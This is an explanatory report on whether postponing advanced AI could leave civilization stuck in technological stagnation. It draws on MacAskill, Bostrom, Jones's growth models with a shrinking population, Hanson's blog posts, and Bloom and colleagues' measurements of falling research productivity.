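# Technological stagnation and civilizational decline as risks of prolonged deferral

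## What deferral means and why stagnation is feared

Deferral means deliberately postponing the development or deployment of a technology while keeping the option of taking it up later. Writers on humanity's long-term future mostly discuss deferring transformative technologies, which would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The usual example is superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The case for waiting is that some mistakes are permanent. A common reply is that while a civilization waits, its population may shrink, its research may yield less and its institutions may become more rigid. It could then spend centuries exposed to pandemics, wars and other hazards that better technology would have brought under control.

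### Proposals to wait

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices. The idea comes from the philosophers Toby Ord, who set it out in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, author of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained the motive by imagining second-century Rome about to develop an immensely powerful technology. Its citizens own slaves and its elites go to the arena to watch people die. If they used the technology to fix their values in place, the result would be terrible and they would not notice. MacAskill thinks people today are better than the Romans but still far from the best moral views, and that closing the gap might take a long period without catastrophes or races for control of the future.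 According to the *End Notes* of *What We Owe the Future*, Ord would for now lock in little more than a commitment to avoid extinction and other terrible outcomes.

MacAskill allows that a long reflection might take only a decade or so, because AI might speed up ethical thinking along with everything else. If humanity reflects with the help of advanced AI, there is much less reason to worry about stagnation. The worry applies when people reflect at human speed and hold off on advanced AI in the meantime.

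Calls to pause or halt AI start from a more immediate fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their proposal is therefore a form of deferral with no set end date.

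Whether deferral leads to stagnation depends heavily on how much it would stop. The narrowest proposals cover a single technique, such as human cloning. Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists who cloned macaque monkeys, said in 2018 that no technical barrier stood in the way of cloning people, and a society can leave that alone with little effect on the rest of its research. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want covers a whole class of technologies, because chips and algorithms have uses all over the economy. The broadest proposal would halt all progress. Few people propose this, but Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work showed how even very long delays in technological development could in theory be best for humanity, if they lowered the risk of existential catastrophe. A halt to everything is stagnation by definition, but a critic who says a narrower ban would cause stagnation has to show that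 the missing technology mattered to all the others.

The length of a pause matters as much. As MacAskill understands the standard growth models, about a century's worth of further technological progress remains before growth tails off. A pause of a few years would end long before then, one of several decades would take up a good part of that time, and one of several centuries would outlast it.

Bostrom's calculations mostly recommend short waits, typically a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. They are not evidence about stagnation, because he counts only the interests of people now alive, and the harm of waiting in his model comes from their deaths, about 170,000 a day. These deaths are a real harm of delay, but a civilization can go on losing people at this rate indefinitely without stagnating or collapsing.

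### Stagnation, decline and two kinds of risk

Stagnation is a long period in which technological progress is close to zero. A world whose medicines, crops and engines were much the same in 2400 as in 2200 would be stagnant, even if its people lived comfortably. Some writers use the word more loosely, for the slower productivity growth of rich countries since about 1970. MacAskill has some sympathy with these writers but says his argument does not depend on their view. Decline is a sustained fall in population, output or technical capability. A population that shrank by a third each generation would be in decline even if incomes held steady.

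An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At 0.1% a year, a figure MacAskill uses for illustration, the chance of such a catastrophe within a century is a little under 10%.

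State risk accumulates for as long as a civilization remains at a given level of technology. The risk of nuclear war, for example, accumulates while the world has nuclear weapons and no defence against them. Transition risk comes from developing or adopting a new technology, however long a civilization waits before doing so. An example is the chance that the first superintelligent system has goals hostile to ours.

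Bostrom compares the choice between them to the one facing a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without treatment carries a small chance of death, and the risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk but may give the patient many healthy years. He uses this comparison instead of the more familiar one with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is perfectly safe. The surgery comparison fits better if civilization's condition is serious. If the background risk is tiny, or falling by itself, the patient should probably wait for a better surgeon.

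### The argument in four premises

The objection to deferral combines four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The deferred technology would have been a main source of future progress.
2. The other sources of progress are weakening.
3. The resulting stagnation would last.
4. A stagnant civilization stays exposed to hazards it cannot yet control.

MacAskill's chapter on stagnation supplies most of the material, although his subject there is stagnation in general and not a policy of waiting.

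The claim that AI would speed up future progress rests on its potential to do research. New technology comes from people working on new ideas, and a machine that could do research would in effect add researchers without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that once research is automated "we're off to the races". *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the loss from stagnation in the same range as the loss from extinction. If a flourishing future would realise half of humanity's potential and a stagnant one a billionth of it, the difference between stagnation and extinction is negligible compared with what both forgo. The arithmetic is right, but it describes a world that never develops AI. A world that waits two hundred years and then develops it has lost two hundred years out of a future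 that might last millions. The comparison is therefore relevant to deferral only because deferral might become permanent.

The claim that other sources are weakening rests on two trends. First, research productivity is falling, meaning that each unit of research effort yields less growth in technology. So far a growing number of researchers has made up for this. Second, that number may stop growing, because birth rates are falling. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant where mortality is low, and MacAskill notes that Africa is the only continent above replacement. In semi-endogenous growth models, lasting growth in living standards requires lasting growth in research effort, so the two trends together push progress towards zero. MacAskill put the odds of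 stagnation this century at about one in three, and later called even that a little high, so Crooked Timber's critical review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) overstates his view when it takes him to mean that stagnation is inevitable.

One reason stagnation might last, according to the What We Owe The Future notes, is that a country trying to grow its population enough to restart progress would see no economic return for hundreds of years, so it would need some other motive. Institutions could add to the delay by slowly becoming less adaptable as organized interests accumulate in a stable society, which the economist Mancur Olson called institutional sclerosis. Values might also shift. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes MacAskill's suggestion that a stagnant world, having less economic use for critical inquiry, would select for values "favouring hierarchy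 and conformity". In the interview, though, he said he was agnostic about whether values would get better or worse.

He does not expect stagnation to be permanent, either. He argues in his notes that a stagnant world would by definition lack artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), and so could not fix one set of values forever. Cultures would keep changing, and over many thousands of years one of them would restart growth. A lasting stagnation therefore means one of centuries or millennia. Bostrom separately warns that a brief moratorium on AI might harden into a permanent one.

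In his claim about exposure, MacAskill borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for a period of heightened extinction risk. His example is a world that can engineer pathogens but has not yet developed the defences against them, which need more advanced technology. If progress stops there, the risk keeps accumulating. He adds in a note that this risk is "purely additive", because a civilization that comes out of stagnation still has to face every danger from later technologies.

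That is true of stagnation that nobody chose. It is less clearly true of deferral, whose supporters expect to use the time to make the later step safer. If they are right, transition risk falls while state risk accumulates, and total risk could rise or fall. The extra state risk is simply added to the total only if nobody learns anything useful during the wait.

### An unsustainable level of technology

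The claim about exposure rests on MacAskill's more general idea that a civilization can reach a level of technology at which it cannot safely remain. It may depend on something that will run out, or have acquired a way of destroying itself, and the remedy requires further technological progress. Stagnating at that level is therefore riskier than it seems. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the book, gives the example of a world stuck forever at 1920s technology, which would have run out of fossil fuel, causing society to collapse. The video applies the same reasoning to the present, where the dangers are engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

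The collapse would have taken centuries to arrive at the rate people burned fuel in the 1920s. According to MacAskill's notes, the world took about 7,400 exajoules of energy from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980, and surface coal alone still held about 7,800 in 2010. But avoiding the collapse did depend on later inventions. Solar cells were first used commercially in 1958, and their cost has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Even today's technology is not enough, since about 27% of emissions come from sources that are hard to replace, such as steel and cement.

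A world stuck in the 1920s would have had a fuel problem, but no nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Progress solved the fuel problem but created others, some of them worse. So the fact that one level of technology was unsustainable is weak evidence about the next. Anyone deciding whether to defer AI needs to know both how dangerous it is to stay at today's level and whether the next level is any safer.

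Do the Math's *Unsustainable Goose Chases* (2024) raises a version of this doubt. The post rejects holding steady at the levels of 1990, the 1950s or 1900, and doubts that even a return to 1800, with a billion people and no fossil fuels, would be enough. MacAskill could agree with that, but the post also argues that continued growth at any rate leads to trouble. They disagree partly because the post is about growth in the scale of human activity on the planet, while MacAskill is writing about growth in what people know how to do. In principle, knowledge can grow while consumption falls. His argument still needs the further assumption that a safe level exists and that people can reach it.

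### How likely stagnation is, and how much deferral adds

The probability that the world stagnates is one quantity, and the probability that deferral causes it to stagnate is another. The second is what a decision to defer should turn on, and it is a difference:

*added risk = P(stagnation, if we defer) − P(stagnation, if we do not)*

As a made-up example, if stagnation has a 30% chance without a ban on AI and a 35% chance with one, the ban adds five percentage points. Attributing the whole 35% to the ban would wrongly include the risk from other causes, such as falling birth rates.

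The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. If AI able to do research is a century or more away, stagnation is fairly likely, but a ban adds little to the risk for a long time because it forbids something nobody can build. If such AI is five years away, stagnation is unlikely as long as development goes ahead, and a long ban would account for most of whatever risk there is. In the notes to his 2022 book, MacAskill took seriously the possibility that AGI would not arrive this century, and cited one estimate that gave it only about a 20% chance by 2100. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described his work as preparing for human-level AI within perhaps a few years. That change should lower his estimate of stagnation overall and raise his estimate of what a long deferral would add to it. He could still support some delays, since in 2022 he already treated stagnation as one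 factor in favour of faster AI among many on both sides.

Most of the evidence concerns stagnation in general. Growth theory, measurements of research output and population projections bear on whether sources of progress other than AI are weakening, and this evidence would be much the same with or without a ban. Economists can also use growth theory to study how much difference AI would make, by including machines as researchers in their models. Evidence on how long stagnation would last comes from historical cases and studies of institutions, including studies of what happens to temporary bans. Models of cumulative risk estimate the danger a stagnant civilization faces over time, though their results depend heavily on the hazard rate the modeller assumes. Individuals and forecasting groups try to combine all of this evidence in probability judgments, but a single figure for stagnation is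 not enough for a decision about deferral, which requires comparing the probabilities with and without it.

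## What growth theory says about a shrinking supply of researchers

Economists model technology as something people produce by looking for new ideas, so they can calculate what happens to it when the number of people falls or when machines take over some of the work.

### Why ideas drive growth

Most goods run out or wear out as people use them, but ideas do not. In GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones illustrated this with an apple and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Only one person can eat the apple, but a billion people can use the theorem at once. A country that doubles its workforce and equipment can therefore double its output without a second copy of every idea. If its ideas improve as well, output more than doubles and income per person rises. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, and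 a larger population contains more people who might add to it.

The semi-endogenous models that Jones and others developed in the 1990s express this in one equation:

*growth rate of A = α · N^λ · A^(−β)*

A is the level of technology and N is the number of researchers. Jones's simplest version counts the whole population as researchers, since anyone might have an idea, but the results are the same if researchers are a fixed share of the population. The constant α sets how productive research is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, doubling their number doubles growth. At lower values, growth less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. At β = 3, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth from the same number of researchers to an eighth.

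If N stays constant, growth slows because A keeps rising and each further percentage gain takes more work. Starting from 2% a year with β = 3, growth works out to 0.5% after 50 years and about 0.3% after 100. Technology still improves without limit, but ever more slowly. Growth holds steady only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β. Long-run growth is then λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 1%, long-run growth is a third of a percent a year.

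### The ceiling when population falls

Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), asked what happens in this model if population shrinks at a constant rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt). Substituting this into the equation and moving all the terms in A to the left gives

*A^(β−1) · dA/dt = α · N₀^λ · e^(−ληt)*

The left side now contains only technology and the right side only time, so each can be integrated separately. Writing g₀ for today's growth rate, which equals α · N₀^λ · A₀^(−β), the solution is

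*A = A₀ · [1 + (βg₀/(λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)*

As time passes the exponential term vanishes, and A approaches a ceiling:

*A₀ · (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)*

For example, if β = 3, λ = 1, initial growth is 2% and the population falls 1% a year, the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.06/0.01 = 7. Its cube root is about 1.9, so technology never exceeds about 1.9 times its present level.

Technology approaches a ceiling because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. With λ = 1, a population that falls 1% a year forever supplies as much research effort in total as today's population would in 100 years if it stayed the same size, and most of that effort comes early. After 300 years the population is 5% of its original size and technology is within 2% of its ceiling, so on this path technology stagnates within the longest deferrals that people discuss.

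In his own calibrations, Jones starts from growth of 1% and takes β from case studies by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. He sets income per person equal to A, so the ceilings below apply to incomes too.

| Case | β | λ | Initial growth | Population decline | Ceiling, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 1.9 |
| Jones, no duplication of research | 3 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.6 |
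| Jones, some duplication | 2 | 0.75 | 1% | 1% | 1.9 |
| Ideas never get harder to find | 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 2.7 |

The last row comes from an older type of model associated with Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ideas and growth. Unlike Jones's model, it gives steady growth forever when the population is constant. When the population shrinks, both models end in stagnation, so that result does not depend on ideas getting harder to find.

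Jones reports that technology would get halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. His formula gives those figures if the population falls 0.5% a year, but he calculates the ceilings using a 1% decline. At 1%, the formula gives about 49 to 73 years (calculated for this report).

Over the first century, though, most of the slowdown comes from β rather than from the shrinking population. In the worked example, growth falls from 2% to about 0.4% after 50 years, but it would have fallen to 0.5% even with a constant population. After 100 years, technology stands at 1.7 times its starting level with a shrinking population and 1.9 times with a constant one. Population decline matters more later, when progress has almost stopped but would still continue slowly if the population were constant.

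Jones told Dave Gilson in *Baby Bust* (2022) that living standards in his model level off but never fall, and that the slowdown is "not right around the corner". But he assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would eventually lose more knowledge than it replaced, and living standards would decline.

All of these parameters come from a period when populations grew. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, economists quoted by James Pethokoukis, think humanity as a whole has never before had too few children to keep its numbers constant, even during wars or pandemics. Nobody has tested the models under these conditions.

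### Expanding Cosmos and Empty Planet

In the outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, living standards stagnate while the population falls towards zero. In the alternative, the Expanding Cosmos, population and income per person both grow without end. Which one occurs depends on whether the total fertility rate settles slightly above or slightly below replacement, a difference that hardly matters to a single family.

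In the second half of his paper, people choose how many children to have. Parents value their children but ignore the chance that one of them will discover something useful to everybody else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. Jones sets the model so that people spend an eighth of their time raising children and population falls 0.5% a year. An imaginary planner who also counted the value of the children's ideas would have people spend 46% of their time raising them. Population would then grow 1.16% a year and incomes 0.43%.

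If society waits too long to adopt the planner's policy, the planner would no longer choose it. Jones tracks the ratio x = A^β/N^λ, which he loosely calls knowledge per person. In his units the growth rate of technology is 1/x, so x rises as growth slows. When x is high, the stock of ideas is so large relative to the population that one more child adds almost nothing to it in proportion. A planner who takes over while technology is growing at 1% a year, or even 0.25%, still chooses a path to the Expanding Cosmos. Once growth has dropped below about 0.1%, the planner's best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By the time the planner wants the population to shrink, incomes can rise only another 31%.

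Starting from 2% growth, Jones's equation for x implies, by simple arithmetic, that the point of no return is about 260 years away, when population would be a little over a quarter of its present size. The delay that matters here is in raising fertility, and postponing AI does not cause that delay. A government could ban advanced AI and subsidise children at the same time, although it would be hard to win support for a policy that took nearly half of everyone's time.

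Jones's model also leaves out wars and pandemics, so its planner puts no value on technology as protection against them. A planner who faced these dangers would have a further reason to keep research going, so the 0.1% threshold should not be read as the point at which further progress stops being worthwhile for a civilization in danger.

### Innovation and the size of the economy

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which should slow progress, but a richer world with better tools can pursue more innovations. Growth has been roughly exponential apart from a few rare jumps, so Hanson infers that the two effects roughly balance. If the economy then shrinks, fewer resources are available to pursue the harder innovations that remain, and the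 rate of innovation falls at least in proportion. He concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt" and will not restart properly until the economy has regained its former size.

A reader objected that half as much innovation is just slower innovation, and that people go on innovating as long as there are people. That is true of any given year, but Hanson's answer is that each period adds less and less to the total. In a growing economy, the latest period always makes up a substantial share of all economic activity so far. In a shrinking economy, that share falls towards zero, and so does the period's contribution to the stock of innovations.

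Jones's version depends on a shrinking population, while Hanson's depends on a shrinking economy, including its machines. Hanson also expects a shrinking economy to lose economies of scale, so firms would drop methods with high fixed costs and keep patching complex systems they would once have replaced. These effects would make the decline steeper than the fall in population alone would make it. But his evidence is that growth stayed steady while population, wealth and knowledge all rose together, and that can't show which of them was responsible. One of his readers pointed out that innovation also made population growth possible, so some of the causation runs the other way.

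### Unused talent

The most practical reply to Jones and Hanson is that only a small share of people do research, and many who could do it well never get the chance. The Yale economist Samuel Kortum (2022) makes this argument in slides discussing Jones's paper, also headed *The End of Economic Growth*. "We hardly tap the potential ingenuity already on Earth," he writes, and he credits a cousin who is an inventor with the point that ideas need a good seedbed. He expects Jones to dismiss this as a "level effect", a one-time gain that leaves long-run growth unchanged. Kortum accepts the description but adds that level effects postpone the problem.

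There is little dispute about the economics of the level effect. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which studies a semi-endogenous model with saving and investment, also finds that population growth drives long-run growth, while research intensity mainly determines how high the growth path lies. The size of the level effect still matters a great deal for a deferral of a century or two. If the number of researchers doubled at once and then fell 1% a year, it would take 69 years to return to today's number. After a tenfold increase, it would take 230 years. In the worked example, doubling the number of researchers raises the ceiling from 1.9 to 2.4 times today's level, and a tenfold increase raises it to 3.9 times. This calculation assumes the new researchers are as good as the old.

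That last assumption is optimistic if researchers already come mostly from the people best suited to the work, but less so if poverty or discrimination has kept able people out. Better education is a weaker remedy. Jones argues that for it to make up for falling numbers of researchers indefinitely, each generation would have to gain more from the same years of schooling than the one before, and data on individual earnings show no such pattern. He told Gilson that one highly educated person could hardly replace a billion people who include an Einstein and an Edison.

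Kortum also doubts that the Empty Planet is so bad. Imagining the last million people on Earth makes him wistful, but he is not sure he cares if they are "only 2.7 times richer than us". A smaller population would put less stress on the planet, and at the right value of x Jones's planner is indifferent between the two futures. This is a fair challenge to the idea that slow growth is bad in itself, but it does not address the worry about exposure to engineered pathogens and other hazards.

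### AI as a substitute for researchers

Jones names AI as a way to avoid the Empty Planet. In the equation, N would include machines that can do everything a researcher does. If the number of such machines grew 5% a year, then with β = 3 and λ = 1, technology would grow about 1.7% a year in the long run (5% × λ/β), even if the human population were falling.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that if AI can replace labour throughout the economy, a society can accumulate labour by reinvesting its output. More output pays for more machine workers, which produce more goods and more ideas, and the ideas raise the output of every machine. In most semi-endogenous models, growth then keeps accelerating. Growth in these models depends on how many workers produce ideas, which is also why it stagnates when N falls.

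Machines that only help human researchers do much less for growth than machines that fully replace them. In the model of *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), computing power can partly replace scientists, and research capital grows roughly twice as fast as the number of scientists. But its long-run growth is still a multiple of population growth, so it is zero if the population doesn't grow. A society that deferred full replacements for researchers but kept the machines that assist them would get a useful boost but still depend on people in the long run.

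Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect less growth from AI than the explosive models predict. In the GovAI webinar, Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern, argued that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve, and pointed out that computers had become enormously faster for decades without economic growth accelerating. Philip Trammell, another speaker, said that if ideas do get harder to find, even self-improving robot researchers would not bring a true singularity, though they could raise the growth rate once if they could do every research task. Rachael Ngai doubted that AI would arrive before population growth reached zero, partly because image-recognition systems identified people drinking coffee in videos less than 10% of the time. That figure is from around 2019, so it is poor evidence about AI now.

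*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft, builds the bottlenecks into a model of automation. Production requires many tasks, all essential, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The paper sets this elasticity at 0.3, which is low. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy's tasks, roughly those done by cognitive labour, would then raise GDP by only about 18%, because the other two-thirds would still limit output.

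Over time the effects are much larger, because automation also helps to produce ideas. Whether this feedback can sustain growth without more people depends on a quantity they call Φ. In the notation used above,

*Φ = (λ/β) · [θ_L + θ_K · s/(1−s)]*

where θ_K is how strongly new ideas improve machines, θ_L is how strongly they improve human work, and s is the share of income that goes to capital. The formula applies when machines take over more and more tasks but never quite all of them. If Φ is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and long-run growth is Φn/(1−Φ), which is zero when population growth n is zero. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population.

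Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ for two cases. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, Φ is 0.95 and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In practice, infinite incomes mean that the model is no longer a useful description.

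Some readers may find the second case too slow, and others too fast. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and reports that the fastest growth Jones and Tonetti consider is 13%. The fastest in their March draft was just under 10%, so they may have revised the figure.

### Deferring AI and leaving the rest

A selective deferral holds back one technology and leaves people free to work on the others. They could keep improving vaccines, crops and batteries, probably with the help of specialised AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The growth equation with human researchers would still apply, and by Jones's calibrations incomes would still rise by a total of 60–90% even if population fell 1% a year forever.

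Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) up to 2023. Their thought experiment stops every new kind of automation across the sector for 73 years, so it is much closer to a general halt than to an AI ban. The figure is also uncertain. They asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call heroic, and the loss is 57% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.1.

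How much other technologies can compensate for missing AI depends first on that elasticity. If it is low and only the forbidden systems can automate some essential research tasks, those tasks will eventually limit progress elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti simulate something similar by supposing that 3% of tasks can never be automated, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. But if automation follows its historical pattern, the result is indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years, so a ban on automating the last few percent of tasks would barely reduce growth until the end of this century.

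For the longer run, Φ decides between the two sides, and what counts is its value with the ban in place:

- If Φ would exceed 1 even without the deferred technology, ordinary automation can sustain growth with a constant population, and the ban costs time.
- If Φ is below 1 with the ban and above 1 without it, the critics are right that deferral removes the main substitute for missing people.
- If Φ is below 1 either way, growth depends on population in both worlds, and AI would raise incomes without preventing eventual stagnation.

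The two calibrations fit the middle case if the first represents a world with the ban and the second a world without it. Jones and Tonetti intended both as futures with AI, however, and the lower figure is too close to 1 to settle much. They also give a rough formula for Φ based on the current speed of automation. Using an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, with everything else unchanged, gives a calculated value of 1.3. Using half the measured speed of automation gives about 0.6. The evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether ordinary automation can sustain growth without a growing population. Both of their simulations also assume that the population grows 1% a year, and a shrinking population would weaken growth considerably in the first case.

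Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone, so the large gains come late. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the same essay. Jones adds that the dangers may come sooner than the gains, because someone who misuses AI needs to break only one essential link, such as the financial system. If he is right, a pause of ten or twenty years would give up little growth and guard against some of the risk, but it would give up a great deal if Bayesian Investor is right about growth by 2040.

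After a longer pause, people might be unable to resume AI development. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the world will see roughly 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation at the usual pace before a standstill lasting centuries. He assumes that the economy grows for another 30 years and then shrinks, halving every 30 to 120 years. Human-level AI would prevent the standstill, but he thinks it will be hard to achieve in time and that deliberately slowing AI makes this harder.

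How much harder a pause makes it to develop AI that can do research depends on how much work remains when the pause begins. In the worked example, where population falls 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of effort at today's number of researchers. A pause of 20 years leaves 82 of those years, a pause of a century leaves 37, and a pause of two centuries leaves 14 (arithmetic). If the AI needs only a few more years of effort, and people preserve what they already know about building it, even the longest of these pauses leaves enough to finish it. If it needs another 50 years, a society that waits a century will have too few people left to finish it.

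## Whether research is becoming less productive

How far technology could advance as the population shrinks depends partly on β, the exponent that measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Economists estimate β by comparing a country's growth with the number of researchers it took. The standard measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. Charles Jones co-wrote the paper and also modelled the Empty Planet, so his calibrations are not independent of these measurements.

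### Growth per researcher

The paper's central quantity is a ratio:

*research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers*

For the whole US economy, A is total factor productivity. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing national spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. If spending and salaries both double, research effort stays the same.

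Many growth models, including Romer's, assume that the ratio of economic growth to research effort is constant. In the US data, this ratio has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Research effort rose 23-fold while growth fell by a factor of less than two, so most of the decline comes from the rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

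β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of technology. With research productivity falling about 5% a year and technology growing about 1.5%, β is a little over 3. In their *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and colleagues got lower figures of 2.5 and 2.6 with two other ways of adjusting for wages. Leopold Aschenbrenner got about 2 in a calculation that appears in the notes to *What We Owe The Future*. He used GDP per person because total factor productivity leaves out the extra capital that new technology makes possible. MacAskill used Aschenbrenner's figure in the book. It implies that each doubling of technology goes with a fourfold increase in research effort, compared with eightfold if β is 3.

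The choice among these figures makes little difference to the ceiling on technology. In the earlier worked example, the ceiling is 2.2 times today's level with a β of 2 and 1.8 times with a β of 3.4. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, it would be much higher, at 7.4 times today's level.

### Chips, crops and medicine

A national average could be misleading because a growing economy makes more kinds of product. Its researchers might be spreading out over more products, with each team as productive as ever. To check this, Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity within particular products, diseases and firms.

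| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (a rise) | −0.9 |
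| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | not given |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | not given |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as it did at the start. Estimates of how far research productivity fell depend on which research is counted. It fell by a factor of 8 on the most conservative measure, and by a factor of 347 if only Intel's spending is counted. The Intel figure is a poor guide to the field because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

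Research in a field can become more productive for a while even if the long-run trend is down, as happened in medicine. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then much less so. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Drug research had become 11 times less productive by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold.

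The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but is weaker. It includes only listed companies that report research spending, and only decades in which they grew. Companies often go public while growing fast and slow down as they age, so some of the measured fall in research productivity may have little to do with ideas.

The chip results also show that a steep fall in research productivity doesn't mean a field is running out of ideas. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but a β of 0.2 means each doubling of chip density took only about 15% more researchers. At the economy-wide β of 3.4, a doubling of technology takes more than ten times as many. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because better chips were so valuable that the industry hired researchers quickly.

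### What counts as an idea

Because ideas have no natural unit, Bloom and colleagues define them so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much the result depends on this choice. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar complaint. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and it seems odd to be surprised that doubling the density again takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

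Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of progress changes between cases. For crops, Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, although yields rose in roughly a straight line. For medicine, they measure years of life saved, because life expectancy has also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that measuring medical progress in percentages, as in the other cases, would show research productivity falling about 1.9-fold, and that a third definition would show it rising slightly.

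The criticism is fair when applied to the word "ideas", but percentages are still the right unit for estimating β. They are less useful for judging whether a civilization can protect itself. If researchers added one good vaccine every year, the percentage growth in the number of vaccines would fall towards zero, but people would still be getting safer.

Another problem with the cases is that each technology may get harder to improve while new ones keep arriving. Guzey and colleagues point out that an economist working a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and would have learned nothing about the transistor. Bloom and colleagues accept this, which is why they also look at the whole economy. They note that even then, researchers could still be inventing new products as productively as before, if their number stayed constant and all the extra research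 went into improving existing products. They think this unlikely, since a growing population would presumably put more people into inventing new products too.

### The fall since 1800

In his notes, MacAskill estimates that research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold since 1800. He reasons that research effort has grown at least 500-fold while producing roughly the same rate of growth at the technological frontier. As evidence of steady growth, he cites productivity in England, which grew about 1.7% a year between 1810 and 1870, within a factor of two of later American rates.

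The figure for effort is the weak part. Aschenbrenner assumed that effort grew 3% a year in the nineteenth century and 4% in the twentieth, for a total increase of about 1,000 times. The nineteenth-century rate is an extrapolation from two pairs of case studies. A rate of 2% for that century would give an increase of about 370 times, and 4% would give about 2,550.

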